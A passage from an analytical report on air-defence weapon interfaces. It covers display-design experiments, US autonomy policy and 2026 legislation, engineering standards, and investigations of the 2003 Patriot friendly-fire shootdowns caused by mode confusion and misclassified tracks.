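| Time to choose a course of action | 81 s | 94 s |
| Workload rating (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Times the officer consulted the written orders | 0.4 | 6.3 |

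All the differences were statistically significant except the one in the time taken to choose a course of action. Nobody chose the wrong course with either display. The officers using RAPTOR knew much more about the situation but did not make measurably better decisions. Hall suggests that the decision was too easy to reveal a difference between the groups, since the officers were experienced and each scenario contained only one decision point.

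The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the ecological principle. Officers with the comparison display had to open reports one by one and add up the figures themselves, so any competent graphical summary might have outperformed that display. The experiment didn't test the claim about unforeseen events either. The officers chose between three prepared plans using criteria they had received in advance, which is closer to following a rule than to reasoning without one. The simulation also paused while they compiled their situation reports, but an air-defence crew would have no such pause. Hall, Shattuck and Bennett (2012), in *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control*, call the ecological display "dramatically more effective", which is fair for finding and reporting information but not for choosing what to do.

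Perhaps the most relevant result for weapons came from a question, added just before the experiment, about how accurate officers thought their reports were. Officers using the comparison display considerably overestimated their accuracy, while those using RAPTOR slightly underestimated theirs, putting it at 94% when it was 98%. Operators who wrongly believe they understand the situation have little reason to hold fire. However, Hall had no hypothesis about confidence beforehand, so this finding needs a separate test.

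Bijsterbosch, in *Ecological interface design*, comes closer to testing the approach itself. Sixteen people controlled simulated air traffic while sensors sometimes failed. When the display explicitly showed the links between means and ends, they detected the failures better, particularly in complex traffic. They also took longer to respond to the computer's advice, apparently because they were using the links to check it. Better detection would probably justify the delay for a weapon operator who has 40 seconds, but one who has ten might finish checking too late to act.

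### Cost, disagreement and hostile intent

After their year on the frigate, Chalmers and colleagues concluded that a complete model would take significant time and money, and recommended applying the method to narrower problems. The later frigate project is the best evidence against the complaint about cost. Chalmers and Lamoureux report that their four analysts had an integrated concept within three weeks of the interviews, or at most 12 person-weeks of work. However, the analysts began with examples from the earlier frigate model, which accounts for some of the savings.

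Different analysts may also produce different models. *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models* (Burns, Bisantz and Roth, 2004) compares two independently developed models of military command and control. The models shared many basic purposes and constraints but differed in how they treated sensors, how closely they linked their parts, and how they represented some abstract constraints. The difference over sensors could matter a great deal, because an analyst who leaves out the condition of the IFF equipment will never derive a display that reveals its failure. The comparison covers only two models, each of a different system, so it can't show how much of the variation comes from the analysts. Chalmers and Lamoureux had their analysts work separately and then agree on a single answer, which probably catches slips but doesn't guarantee that another team would agree.

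Hostile intent is harder for the method to handle than physical processes are. In a power plant, a designer can calculate a balance of mass or energy from measured flows, and physical laws govern that balance. A frigate has no instrument that measures what a pilot intends to do. If a display must show "probable intent", a person or software has to guess it, and showing that guess with the same certainty as a measured speed could mislead the operator just as a wrong label does.

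Chalmers and colleagues respond by giving the external entity purposes of its own, which may support, oppose or have nothing to do with the frigate's. Physical laws still limit what it can do. An attacker cannot fly further than its fuel allows or turn more sharply than its airframe permits. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) reviews displays that show limits of this kind to drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers. A weapon display could show where an aircraft might be in 30 seconds and whether it could threaten the ship from there. But an airliner and an attacker may be able to reach the same places, so the operator would still need other evidence to tell them apart.

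## What military policies and design standards require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets out US policy on weapon interfaces in three short clauses. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the three clauses specify how the interface must support that judgment. They differ only slightly from those in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the 2023 directive replaced.

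| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "Readily understandable to trained operators" | The same, for example by showing which actions fall to the operator and which the system will take |
| Feedback | "Traceable" feedback on system status | "Transparent" feedback on system status |
| Switching | Clear procedures for turning system functions on and off | Unchanged |

The example added to the first clause is the most useful change because it addresses mode confusion, which is acting on a wrong belief about which mode the system is in or what that mode does. It is only an illustration, so a designer could comply in some other way. The Pentagon's general reason for the rewording was to have people inside and outside the department understand the directive in the same way, according to Michael Horowitz, who directed its office for emerging capabilities policy, in Breaking Defense's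 *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023).

Neither version defines "traceable" or "transparent". Traceable feedback presumably lets someone follow a status message back to its cause. A separate, similar clause in the 2023 directive requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. An engineer at a depot might count as relevant personnel, so the clause doesn't guarantee that the crew can trace anything during an engagement.

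All three interface clauses concern the machine. Feedback on system status would include whether the launcher is ready and which mode is on. No clause explicitly requires the display to show why a track is labeled "hostile", how old the evidence is, or how many seconds remain for a decision, so a console could meet the literal wording while showing the operator only the label. A strict reviewer could still insist on the other information, because the stated purpose of the clauses is to let operators make informed decisions about engaging targets.

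Turning off a function is also different from stopping a weapon in flight. For stopping a weapon, the directive's definitions require more than its interface clauses do. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon must let operators end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Every covered weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The 2012 version limited only the time.

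The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to select and attack new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence. The omission has a limited effect, because a weapon designed to pick new targets after losing its link would no longer count as semi-autonomous and would normally need approval from senior officials. But engineers no longer have an explicit instruction, and the restriction now depends on how the weapon is classified.

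### Where the checks apply

Before the US military fields an autonomous weapon, three senior officials have to verify that it meets the interface clauses. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects. The exemption appears to cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, although misclassified tracks on Patriot contributed to the friendly-fire deaths of 2003. The service that builds an exempt weapon still has to follow the clauses, but the three officials don't verify that it has. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

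The directive doesn't apply to munitions that the operator guides by hand, which probably include a small drone flown manually all the way to its target. It also doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, so its interface clauses may not cover software that recommends targets from a separate computer. This omission is significant because wrong recommendations misled people in the experiment by Rovira and colleagues.

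Even for covered weapons, the central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats defended this in 2016 by arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances. In the article's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. The operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks. An interface could send the new positions back to the operator for another decision, provided that the radio link still worked.

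### The ordered revision and the 2027 defence bill

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which promotes faster adoption of AI across national security work. The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that it must be possible to monitor a system's operation and results and correct them as needed. It does not specify who does the monitoring or whether the correction has to come before a weapon hits something. It also does not mention interfaces or operators, so it does not clarify the three clauses.

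The deadline was 3 September 2026. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon has issued one since, so the 2023 clauses may no longer be in force.

Congress has been working on rules of its own. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify part of what it requires:

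- operators can supervise the system, and can intervene or terminate its operation
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
- the people in control receive adequate monitoring data
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

This is more specific than the directive, especially about target selection. However, recording the logic helps investigators afterwards without necessarily showing the operator anything on screen. Manual control is also a doubtful fail-safe against a mass attack, because people who have been supervising automation often perform poorly when they suddenly have to take over.

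The Senate draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That could fill a gap in the evidence, since accident investigations seldom cover near misses. The draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

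According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the committee's draft would essentially ban lethal force by AI or autonomous systems without appropriate levels of human judgment. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. A bill text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) defines two "levels of human judgment", one for weapons that pose little or no risk to people if they fail to act as designed, and one for weapons that pose moderate to high risk. Because the levels are defined by the weapon's risk, how much judgment its operator can exercise would depend on what the law required at each level.

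The House committee's version would instruct the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leave most of the specifics to the department. The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before, and the main objection in both chambers was the war in Iran. Congress was still weighing additions to the annual defence bill in early December, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), so the Senate's interface provisions were not yet law.

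### What the engineering standards add

The US military's main source of detailed engineering criteria for interfaces is MIL-STD-1472, whose edition H dates from 2020. It covers legibility, colours, labels, alarms, spacing between controls, and guards against accidental operation of controls such as launch switches. Two-action firing controls also help prevent accidental launch. The standard's criteria are the easiest requirements to check, because an inspector can measure the height of a character or the gap between two controls. They can make the label "hostile" easy to read from the operator's seat, but they don't address whether the label is correct.

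MIL-STD-46855 requires the manufacturer to analyse the mission, divide functions between people and equipment, study the critical tasks, and test the result with people. These steps overlap with the cognitive work analysis that Chalmers and colleagues applied to frigates, but they are organised more around functions and tasks than around the limits of the work domain. A Pentagon instruction, DoDI 5000.95 of 2022, requires acquisition programmes to plan for human systems integration (HSI), the part of systems engineering that fits equipment, staffing and training to human abilities. The instruction is meant to prevent mistakes such as designing a console for three operators when the unit will have only two.

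Directive 3000.09 requires edition E of MIL-STD-882, a standard for system safety. Engineers list the hazards, rate each one by severity and probability, and reduce the risk in a fixed order of preference. They should first try to eliminate the hazard through design, then reduce it by altering the design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training only as a last resort. Under this order, a manufacturer that can fix a confusing mode indicator should do so rather than give operators more training.

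The standard also bases how thoroughly engineers must examine software partly on how much control it has. Suppose a program labels tracks, and the engineers treat an attack on an airliner as a catastrophic mishap. If they class the label as information that merely influences the operator's decision, the software falls into the third of five criticality levels, and they must analyse its requirements and architecture. If the operator must act on the display at once to prevent the mishap, the software falls into the first level, and they must also analyse its detailed design and code. Both levels require in-depth safety testing.

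The less demanding treatment assumes that the operator is a real safeguard, which seems optimistic when the operator has only ten seconds to check an identity label. Before putting the software in the lower category, a cautious safety team would want evidence that operators catch wrong labels.

The international standard ISO 9241-210, whose 2019 edition applies to interactive systems in general, calls for designers to study the users and their surroundings, involve users throughout, and revise the design after testing it with them. It describes a process but sets no criteria for passing. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in 2024, governs "dependable" AI. It implements the ministry's AI principles, one of which requires designers to build in ways for the relevant people to understand a system and its outputs. This improves on the American wording about system status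 because it covers outputs, such as a label identifying something as hostile.

| Document | Force |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon, with a possible waiver of the senior review |
| DoDI 5000.95 | Binding on Pentagon acquisition programmes |
| MIL-STD-882 | Required by Directive 3000.09 for the weapons it covers; binding on manufacturers through contracts |
| MIL-STD-1472 and MIL-STD-46855 | Binding on a manufacturer where the contract cites them, often in tailored form |
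| ISO 9241-210 | Voluntary unless a contract adopts it |
| JSP 936 | Part 1 is binding within the UK Ministry of Defence; part 2 is guidance |

International recommendations are not binding, but they show what the national rules leave out. Puscas's report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) treats observability, predictability and directability as the qualities an interface should support. The 2023 directive roughly covers all three in its clauses on status, on what the system will do, and on turning functions on and off. Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, recommend that governments combine three kinds of control: limits on what the weapon may attack, for how long and over what area; limits on the environments in which forces use it; and measures to ensure that people can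 supervise it and intervene. The first two still work when an attack is too fast for the operator to step in.

The measures in the UN expert group's agreed 2023 report are closer to the first kind of control. The report calls on governments, where necessary, to limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and to give operators suitable training and instructions. Neither these measures nor the group's later phrase about "context-appropriate" judgement and control concerns displays.

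### Turning one clause into a test

The Department of Defense's under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of these weapons that don't involve AI. Two honest testers could disagree about whether a console is "readily understandable to trained operators," so that phrase is not yet such a requirement. The hypothetical version below covers one thing an operator needs to understand, which is what the system is about to do.

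| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | The console shows 12 tracks and changes engagement mode without a spoken announcement. The tester marks one track, and the operator states whether the system will fire at it if nobody touches the controls. |
| Time limit | 5 seconds |
| Error rate | Where the system would fire, at most 1% of answers are wrong or late. Where it would wait, at most 5% are. |
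| Test population | Qualified operators from ordinary units, with the standard training course and nothing extra, who had no part in the design and have not seen the scenarios |

The time limit comes from the earlier example, in which five missiles arrived together and the operator had ten seconds for each. An operator who spends five of those seconds working out what the machine will do has five left to judge the track. The requirement needs two error rates because an operator who always answered "it will fire" would never make the more dangerous mistake, even with no understanding of the machine. Fixing the length of the training course prevents a manufacturer from getting a bad display approved by drilling the test crew for a month.

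Showing that the rate of dangerous errors is below 1% takes many trials. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. So 299 trials without an error would show with 95% confidence that the display meets the requirement. This test is strict, since a display with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only about 22% of the time. Allowing one error makes the test easier for such a display to pass, but raises the number of trials to 473.

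The trials are also not fully independent. If ten operators complete 30 trials each, one who misunderstands the automatic mode might fail most of them, and even if all ten understand it, their results would reveal little about other operators. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 95% of operators can meet the standard would require 59 randomly chosen operators to take the test and all pass. If only eight took part, as in the Dutch naval trial, a perfect result would show with the same confidence only that at least 69% of operators could do it.

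A console could pass this test and still mislead its crew about what is in the sky. The contract would also need to require a test in which some of the labels are wrong and the operator has to find them.

### Speed and friendly fire

Recruiting 59 qualified operators and building the scenarios could take months, and the Pentagon's leadership now treats some delays as risks in themselves. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a memo of 5 November 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructs officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. The memo concerns approvals for buying and fielding equipment, not an operator's decision whether to fire.

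There is a good case for the memo. Unauthorised drones have been appearing over US bases in growing numbers, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, and careful testing of the console does not protect a base that has no working defence. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a spokesperson for the task force objected to "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Under Directive 3000.09, too, safety has to leave room for action, since the directive's definition of minimising failure rules out simply never engaging targets. The November memo also keeps legal reviews and directs officials to send completed ones to the Pentagon's general counsel.

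Senator Ruben Gallego raised the opposite concern in June, after the president ordered a rapid update of the directive. The first of six questions in his letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026) is how the new version will prevent friendly fire against US service members. The question covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as well as targeting recommendations from AI decision-support systems, to which the existing interface clauses may not apply. Gallego also asked how the department would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy could manipulate a system to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. Such an incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights.

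The two positions conflict less if the delay comes from paperwork. Removing a duplicate signature gets a defence to a base sooner without making its display harder to understand. If the delay comes from testing with operators, the faster schedule removes the main opportunity to discover before combat that crews misread the screen. The memo's method of recording delay could then skew decisions, because holding up a system for another test creates an entry immediately, while the harm from skipping the test appears only if something goes wrong. MIL-STD-882 partly offsets this by requiring an official with the right authority to accept the remaining safety risk before people are exposed to it. An approver with both records could compare the risk of leaving a base undefended for another month with the risk of giving its crew a console not tested on ordinary operators.

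## Investigations of engagement mode confusion in air and missile defence

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. In the second accident, an officer ordered the launchers to get ready, apparently without realising that in the system's current mode, ready launchers would fire automatically. This is one of the clearest known cases of mode confusion in air defence. The first accident fits the term less well, although accounts of Patriot usually treat the two together.

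### What the modes do

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot's modes with those of Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system.

| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | The operator assigns an identity (manual) or the system does (automatic) | The operator assigns an identity, or pre-set rules do |
| Firing only on the operator's action | Semi-automatic: the system finds and ranks threats | "Auto SM": the system finds threats and notifies the operator |
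| Firing unless the operator stops it | Automatic: the system fires at threats that meet set criteria | "Auto-Special": the same |

Aegis crews call the pre-set rules "doctrines" and can switch them on separately or together. A hypothetical doctrine might label a track hostile if it is within 40 kilometres of the ship, flies above a certain speed, heads towards the ship and does not answer an IFF query. If the track also met the criteria for Auto-Special, the ship would fire unless somebody intervened. Whoever switches on such doctrines is deciding how the ship will treat aircraft that have not appeared yet.

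The settings also interact. When identification is manual and engagement is automatic, labelling a track hostile may be enough to make the system fire at it. The names can also be misleading, since the operator still has to fire in "Auto SM".

John Hawley, the Army Research Laboratory psychologist who co-wrote *The Human Side of Automation*, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer at the manufacturer explaining that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where the software is much more likely to misclassify a track. Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode is almost all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot,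 it instructed crews not to use this mode. Apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 led the Army to reconsider, and CSET reports that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT student slides, uses Army material to describe the console. Its map shows friendly tracks in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red. The engage and override buttons are in front of the operator, and a separate panel shows attack warnings and the weapon control status. It is harder to establish how clearly the console showed the engagement mode, because the public summaries of the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board's review do not describe the mode indicator. One defence analyst told MIT Technology Review that the unclassified material was "pretty vague".

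### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, two Tornados were returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, including types Iraq was not known to have.

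The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The Tornado did not answer an IFF query, probably because its equipment had lost power. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

Sources disagree about which mode Patriot was in during the shootdowns. Bertuccelli reports a belief that it was in automatic mode, while CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents it was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The British account of a crew deciding whether to fire fits semi-automatic mode better. If Patriot was in that mode, the crew understood what their action would do and were wrong only about the target.

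The crew could have waited, and the British board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, it could have destroyed their radar and perhaps killed them while they waited. They could also have called up the track's history on the console, which might have raised doubts if it showed an aircraft flying steadily before it descended. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so messages to headquarters had to go by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the accident, considers that route too slow for asking headquarters to have helped.

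The value of these options depends on how much time the crew had, and the sources give very different figures. The British summary gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than 10 seconds. These figures may be measured from different moments. With a minute, the crew could have checked the track's history and still fired in time, but ten seconds would have allowed little more than trusting the symbol or rejecting it.

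### The F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, batteries began to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system engaged anything. The effect of readying a launcher now depended on the engagement mode:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if the operator authorises it |
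| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless the operator stops it |

Readying the launchers in semi-automatic mode only prepares them to fire, but in automatic mode the same action fires a missile if the system already has a target that meets its criteria.

On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley writes that there was no missile, and that electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track. If the same interference had affected both radars, the two reports would not be independent evidence of a missile, even though they would look like confirmation.

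The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile, but it found an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

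The director could have had the batteries switch to semi-automatic mode before readying the launchers. After launch, someone could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board concluded that there was enough evidence at the time to justify this, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley attributes the finding to hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

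It is not clear how long the director had. Bertuccelli gives a flight time of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and allows 10 to 60 seconds for a crew to verify and identify a target, but these are general figures. A director who believed he was only preparing to fire also had no reason to use the time for a final check.

Hawley wrote in his 2007 report that the jet was misclassified as a ballistic missile, but his 2017 account describes a false track that led an interceptor to a jet nearby. If the later account is right, a display that distinguished aircraft from missiles more clearly would have helped only if it also gave operators reason to doubt that the track was real.

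### Two out of eleven

The Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's fratricide rate in 2003 at 18% of engagements. Hawley reports that this figure is based on 11 engagements by US batteries, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft. One fewer accident would have lowered the rate to 10%, and one more would have raised it to 25%. Treating the engagements as independent trials gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the crews changed their procedure between the accidents.

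The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had engaged 98 missiles and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 2%, but just as many people would have died. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, instead compares the accidents with some 41,000 coalition flights. That comes to about one aircraft lost per 20,000 flights, which measures the risk to a pilot, whereas the 18% is the share of Patriot launches that were mistakes.

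The large number of friendly flights made missile labels less reliable. If the software misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false missile labels over 41,000 flights, against nine real missiles, so roughly three in ten of its missile labels would be wrong. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, argued that if Patriot could not tell an aircraft from a missile, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

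Like any accident investigation, the inquiries can show how particular settings and beliefs led to a launch, but not how often the same console worked well. Counts of launches also leave out decisions to hold fire. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports six Iraqi missiles that Patriot did not engage because of where they were going to land. No similar public count exists of aircraft that the software labelled as missiles but the crew did not fire on.

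### Competing explanations

| Explanation | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Broad criteria matched a descending aircraft | Interference produced a false missile track |
| Mode and display design | Weak, if the crew authorised the launch | Strong: readying the launchers released the weapon |
| Training | The crew had learned to fire early and trust the system | The director did not know, or did not recall, what his order would do |
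| Organisation | The battery had little contact with headquarters | The director gave the order at battalion level, while the batteries were in automatic mode |

Probably neither battery would have fired without a false missile label. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but Hawley writes that the Army assumed operators would make up for this and never tested the assumption. Misclassification therefore explains why the crews needed to exercise judgment, but not why they failed to, which the other explanations address.

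The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the design problem to procurement, saying that the military fixed the software's requirements early and heard from operators only when changes had become expensive. In it, Hawley recalls that on an early Patriot interface, "an insect could land on it even and change the settings", and that the Army fielded the interface because it had already spent the money. His account is good evidence that the Army accepted a bad interface, but not that the same defect contributed to the 2003 friendly-fire incidents.

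There is strong evidence that the training was at fault in the Tornado shootdown. The Ministry of Defence reports that the crew were fully trained, but that their training covered generic threats and gave them no practice at spotting false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command cleared them of negligence and found that they had followed the rules. Because the crew shot down an ally while following their training and the rules, both were probably inadequate. Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Better training might have saved the F/A-18 too, but only if the director had remembered a hidden consequence of a routine order while he believed a missile was on its way.

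McCarthy makes the fullest case for an organisational explanation, though only for the Tornado. The thesis uses a method devised by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, based on the idea that accidents tend to happen when a controller's understanding of a process no longer matches the process. Mode confusion is a special case of this. McCarthy finds shortcomings at seven levels of command, from the battery and the aircrew to the combined headquarters. For example, the battalion let the battery operate with only one means of identifying friendly aircraft, and the air command's landing procedures did not account for where Patriot batteries were. These shortcomings plausibly contributed to the accident, but the method involves looking for inadequate control at every level and might find some in operations that ended safely. It also does not rank the faults, so it does not show which repair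 would have done most to save the aircraft.

CSET compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The Army preferred to let Patriot operate automatically and trained crews in rote drills. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify a track, even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode, and warned them that equipment could fail. The Navy's preference for human decisions did not prevent such accidents. The crew of USS Vincennes were using Aegis when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, after misreading correct information from the system. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that another Navy ship, USS Gettysburg, more recently shot down one of the Navy's own jets over the Red Sea.

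The comparison shows that two services can run similar machines in different ways, so the technology did not force the Army to make automatic engagement the default. It cannot show which approach is safer, because ships and land batteries face different threats, and a few accidents on each side are not enough to calculate accident rates without a measure of exposure.

### Changes to the console and the rules

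The most useful warning for the director on 2 April would have been "readying the launchers now will fire at this track". The word "automatic" on a panel would not have been enough, because he would still have had to combine it with the state of the launchers and the presence of a target to predict what would happen. The warning also needed to appear at battalion headquarters, where he gave the order. A better display would show the consequence of the current settings, such as "will fire at track 12 in 8 seconds" or "waiting for approval".

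A console should also announce a change in what the system will do, even when nobody has touched the mode switch. Keeping the launchers on standby changed the effect of the order to ready them, although the order and the control stayed the same. Announcing every small change would make the important ones hard to notice during an attack, so it seems better to announce only changes that add or remove a track the system will fire at.

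Separate settings for missiles and aircraft would be another improvement, since a crew may need automatic fire against missiles but rarely against aircraft. They would have done little in 2003, because both launches were at tracks the system had classed as missiles. Some separation by target type apparently existed already, since Hawley describes the batteries in the F/A-18 accident as being in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. To help when an aircraft is misclassified, the system would have to hold a doubtful track for an operator instead of treating it as a missile.

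The best default depends on the threat. Patriot had nine missiles to stop among 41,000 friendly flights, so there was a good case for having it wait for approval by default and letting crews switch to automatic fire during a mass attack. Hawley accepts that large numbers of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot.

The Army and the Air Force made several changes after the accidents:

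| Change | Known effect |
|---|---|
| Launchers kept on standby, after the Tornado | Contributed to the F/A-18 accident |
| Air Force authorisation for every Patriot shot, after the F/A-18 | No further launches in that war, but no more missiles to stop either |
| "Weapon Safe", a control that makes the system wait for consent to each engagement | Hawley reports no error rates |
| Training that includes cases like those of 2003 and teaches crews to question a classification | Similar mistakes recurred in later tests |

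The Air Force's restriction was the most drastic. It removed the risk that a battery would shoot down an aircraft on its own authority, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to obtain approval. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017. By then, the Army had not substantially lengthened Patriot training and still moved operators on before they became fully proficient.

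Of the changes, Weapon Safe bears most directly on mode confusion. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it blocks automatic fire as standby did, but without standby's drawback. Presumably this is because the block has its own control, so a crew can ready its launchers without also permitting them to fire. If Weapon Safe had been on, it should have stopped the launch that followed the director's order. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that fired on it appears to have consented to the launch.

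## Investigations of mistaken identity on air-defence displays

A crew can know what its controls will do and still fire at the wrong aircraft if the display gives that aircraft the wrong identity or none. Crews made this mistake with an Iranian airliner in 1988, a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 and a US Navy jet in 2024. Official investigators traced each error to a different weakness in the process of identifying an aircraft and labelling it on the screen.

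### How a track gets its identity

The most direct evidence of an aircraft's identity comes from identification friend or foe (IFF). The aircraft's transponder replies automatically to a coded signal, and the console attaches the reply to the track at that position. Airliners and most military aircraft can reply to the civil form of the signal, giving their altitude and a number assigned by air traffic controllers. The military form is encrypted (the current US version is Mode 5), so a valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

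Friendly ships and aircraft also report their positions over data links. On Link 16, the network US and allied forces use, each participant automatically sends its location and identity, as Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains. The console then has to match that report to its radar track. If the report is out of date, the software may show the same aircraft twice, as a friend in one place and as an unknown a few kilometres away. CNA's *Navy Interoperability* traces such problems to systems that misinterpret a message or never receive it, even though all messages are supposed to follow common standards.

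Speed, height and route are weaker evidence. A jet descending to land can resemble a missile, as the Tornado did to the Patriot battery in Kuwait. Planners tell returning aircraft which routes and heights to use, so a track that keeps to them is probably friendly. An operator can also enter an identity by hand after a radio call or a remark from a colleague.

The display usually reduces all of this to one word or symbol beside the track. The danger to an aircraft labelled "unknown" depends on the weapon control state, a standing order that, according to Forces News, defines when missile crews can engage. Under "weapons tight", crews may fire only at tracks they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Forces News suggests that a jet whose IFF fails could radio its carrier, which would then put the escorts under a stricter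 state. That works only if the jet's crew knows about the fault, which they may not if the faulty equipment is on the ship.

### What a missing reply means

IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile. An aircraft may fail to reply because it is hostile, or because its transponder is broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. The ship may also have failed to send the signal or receive the reply.

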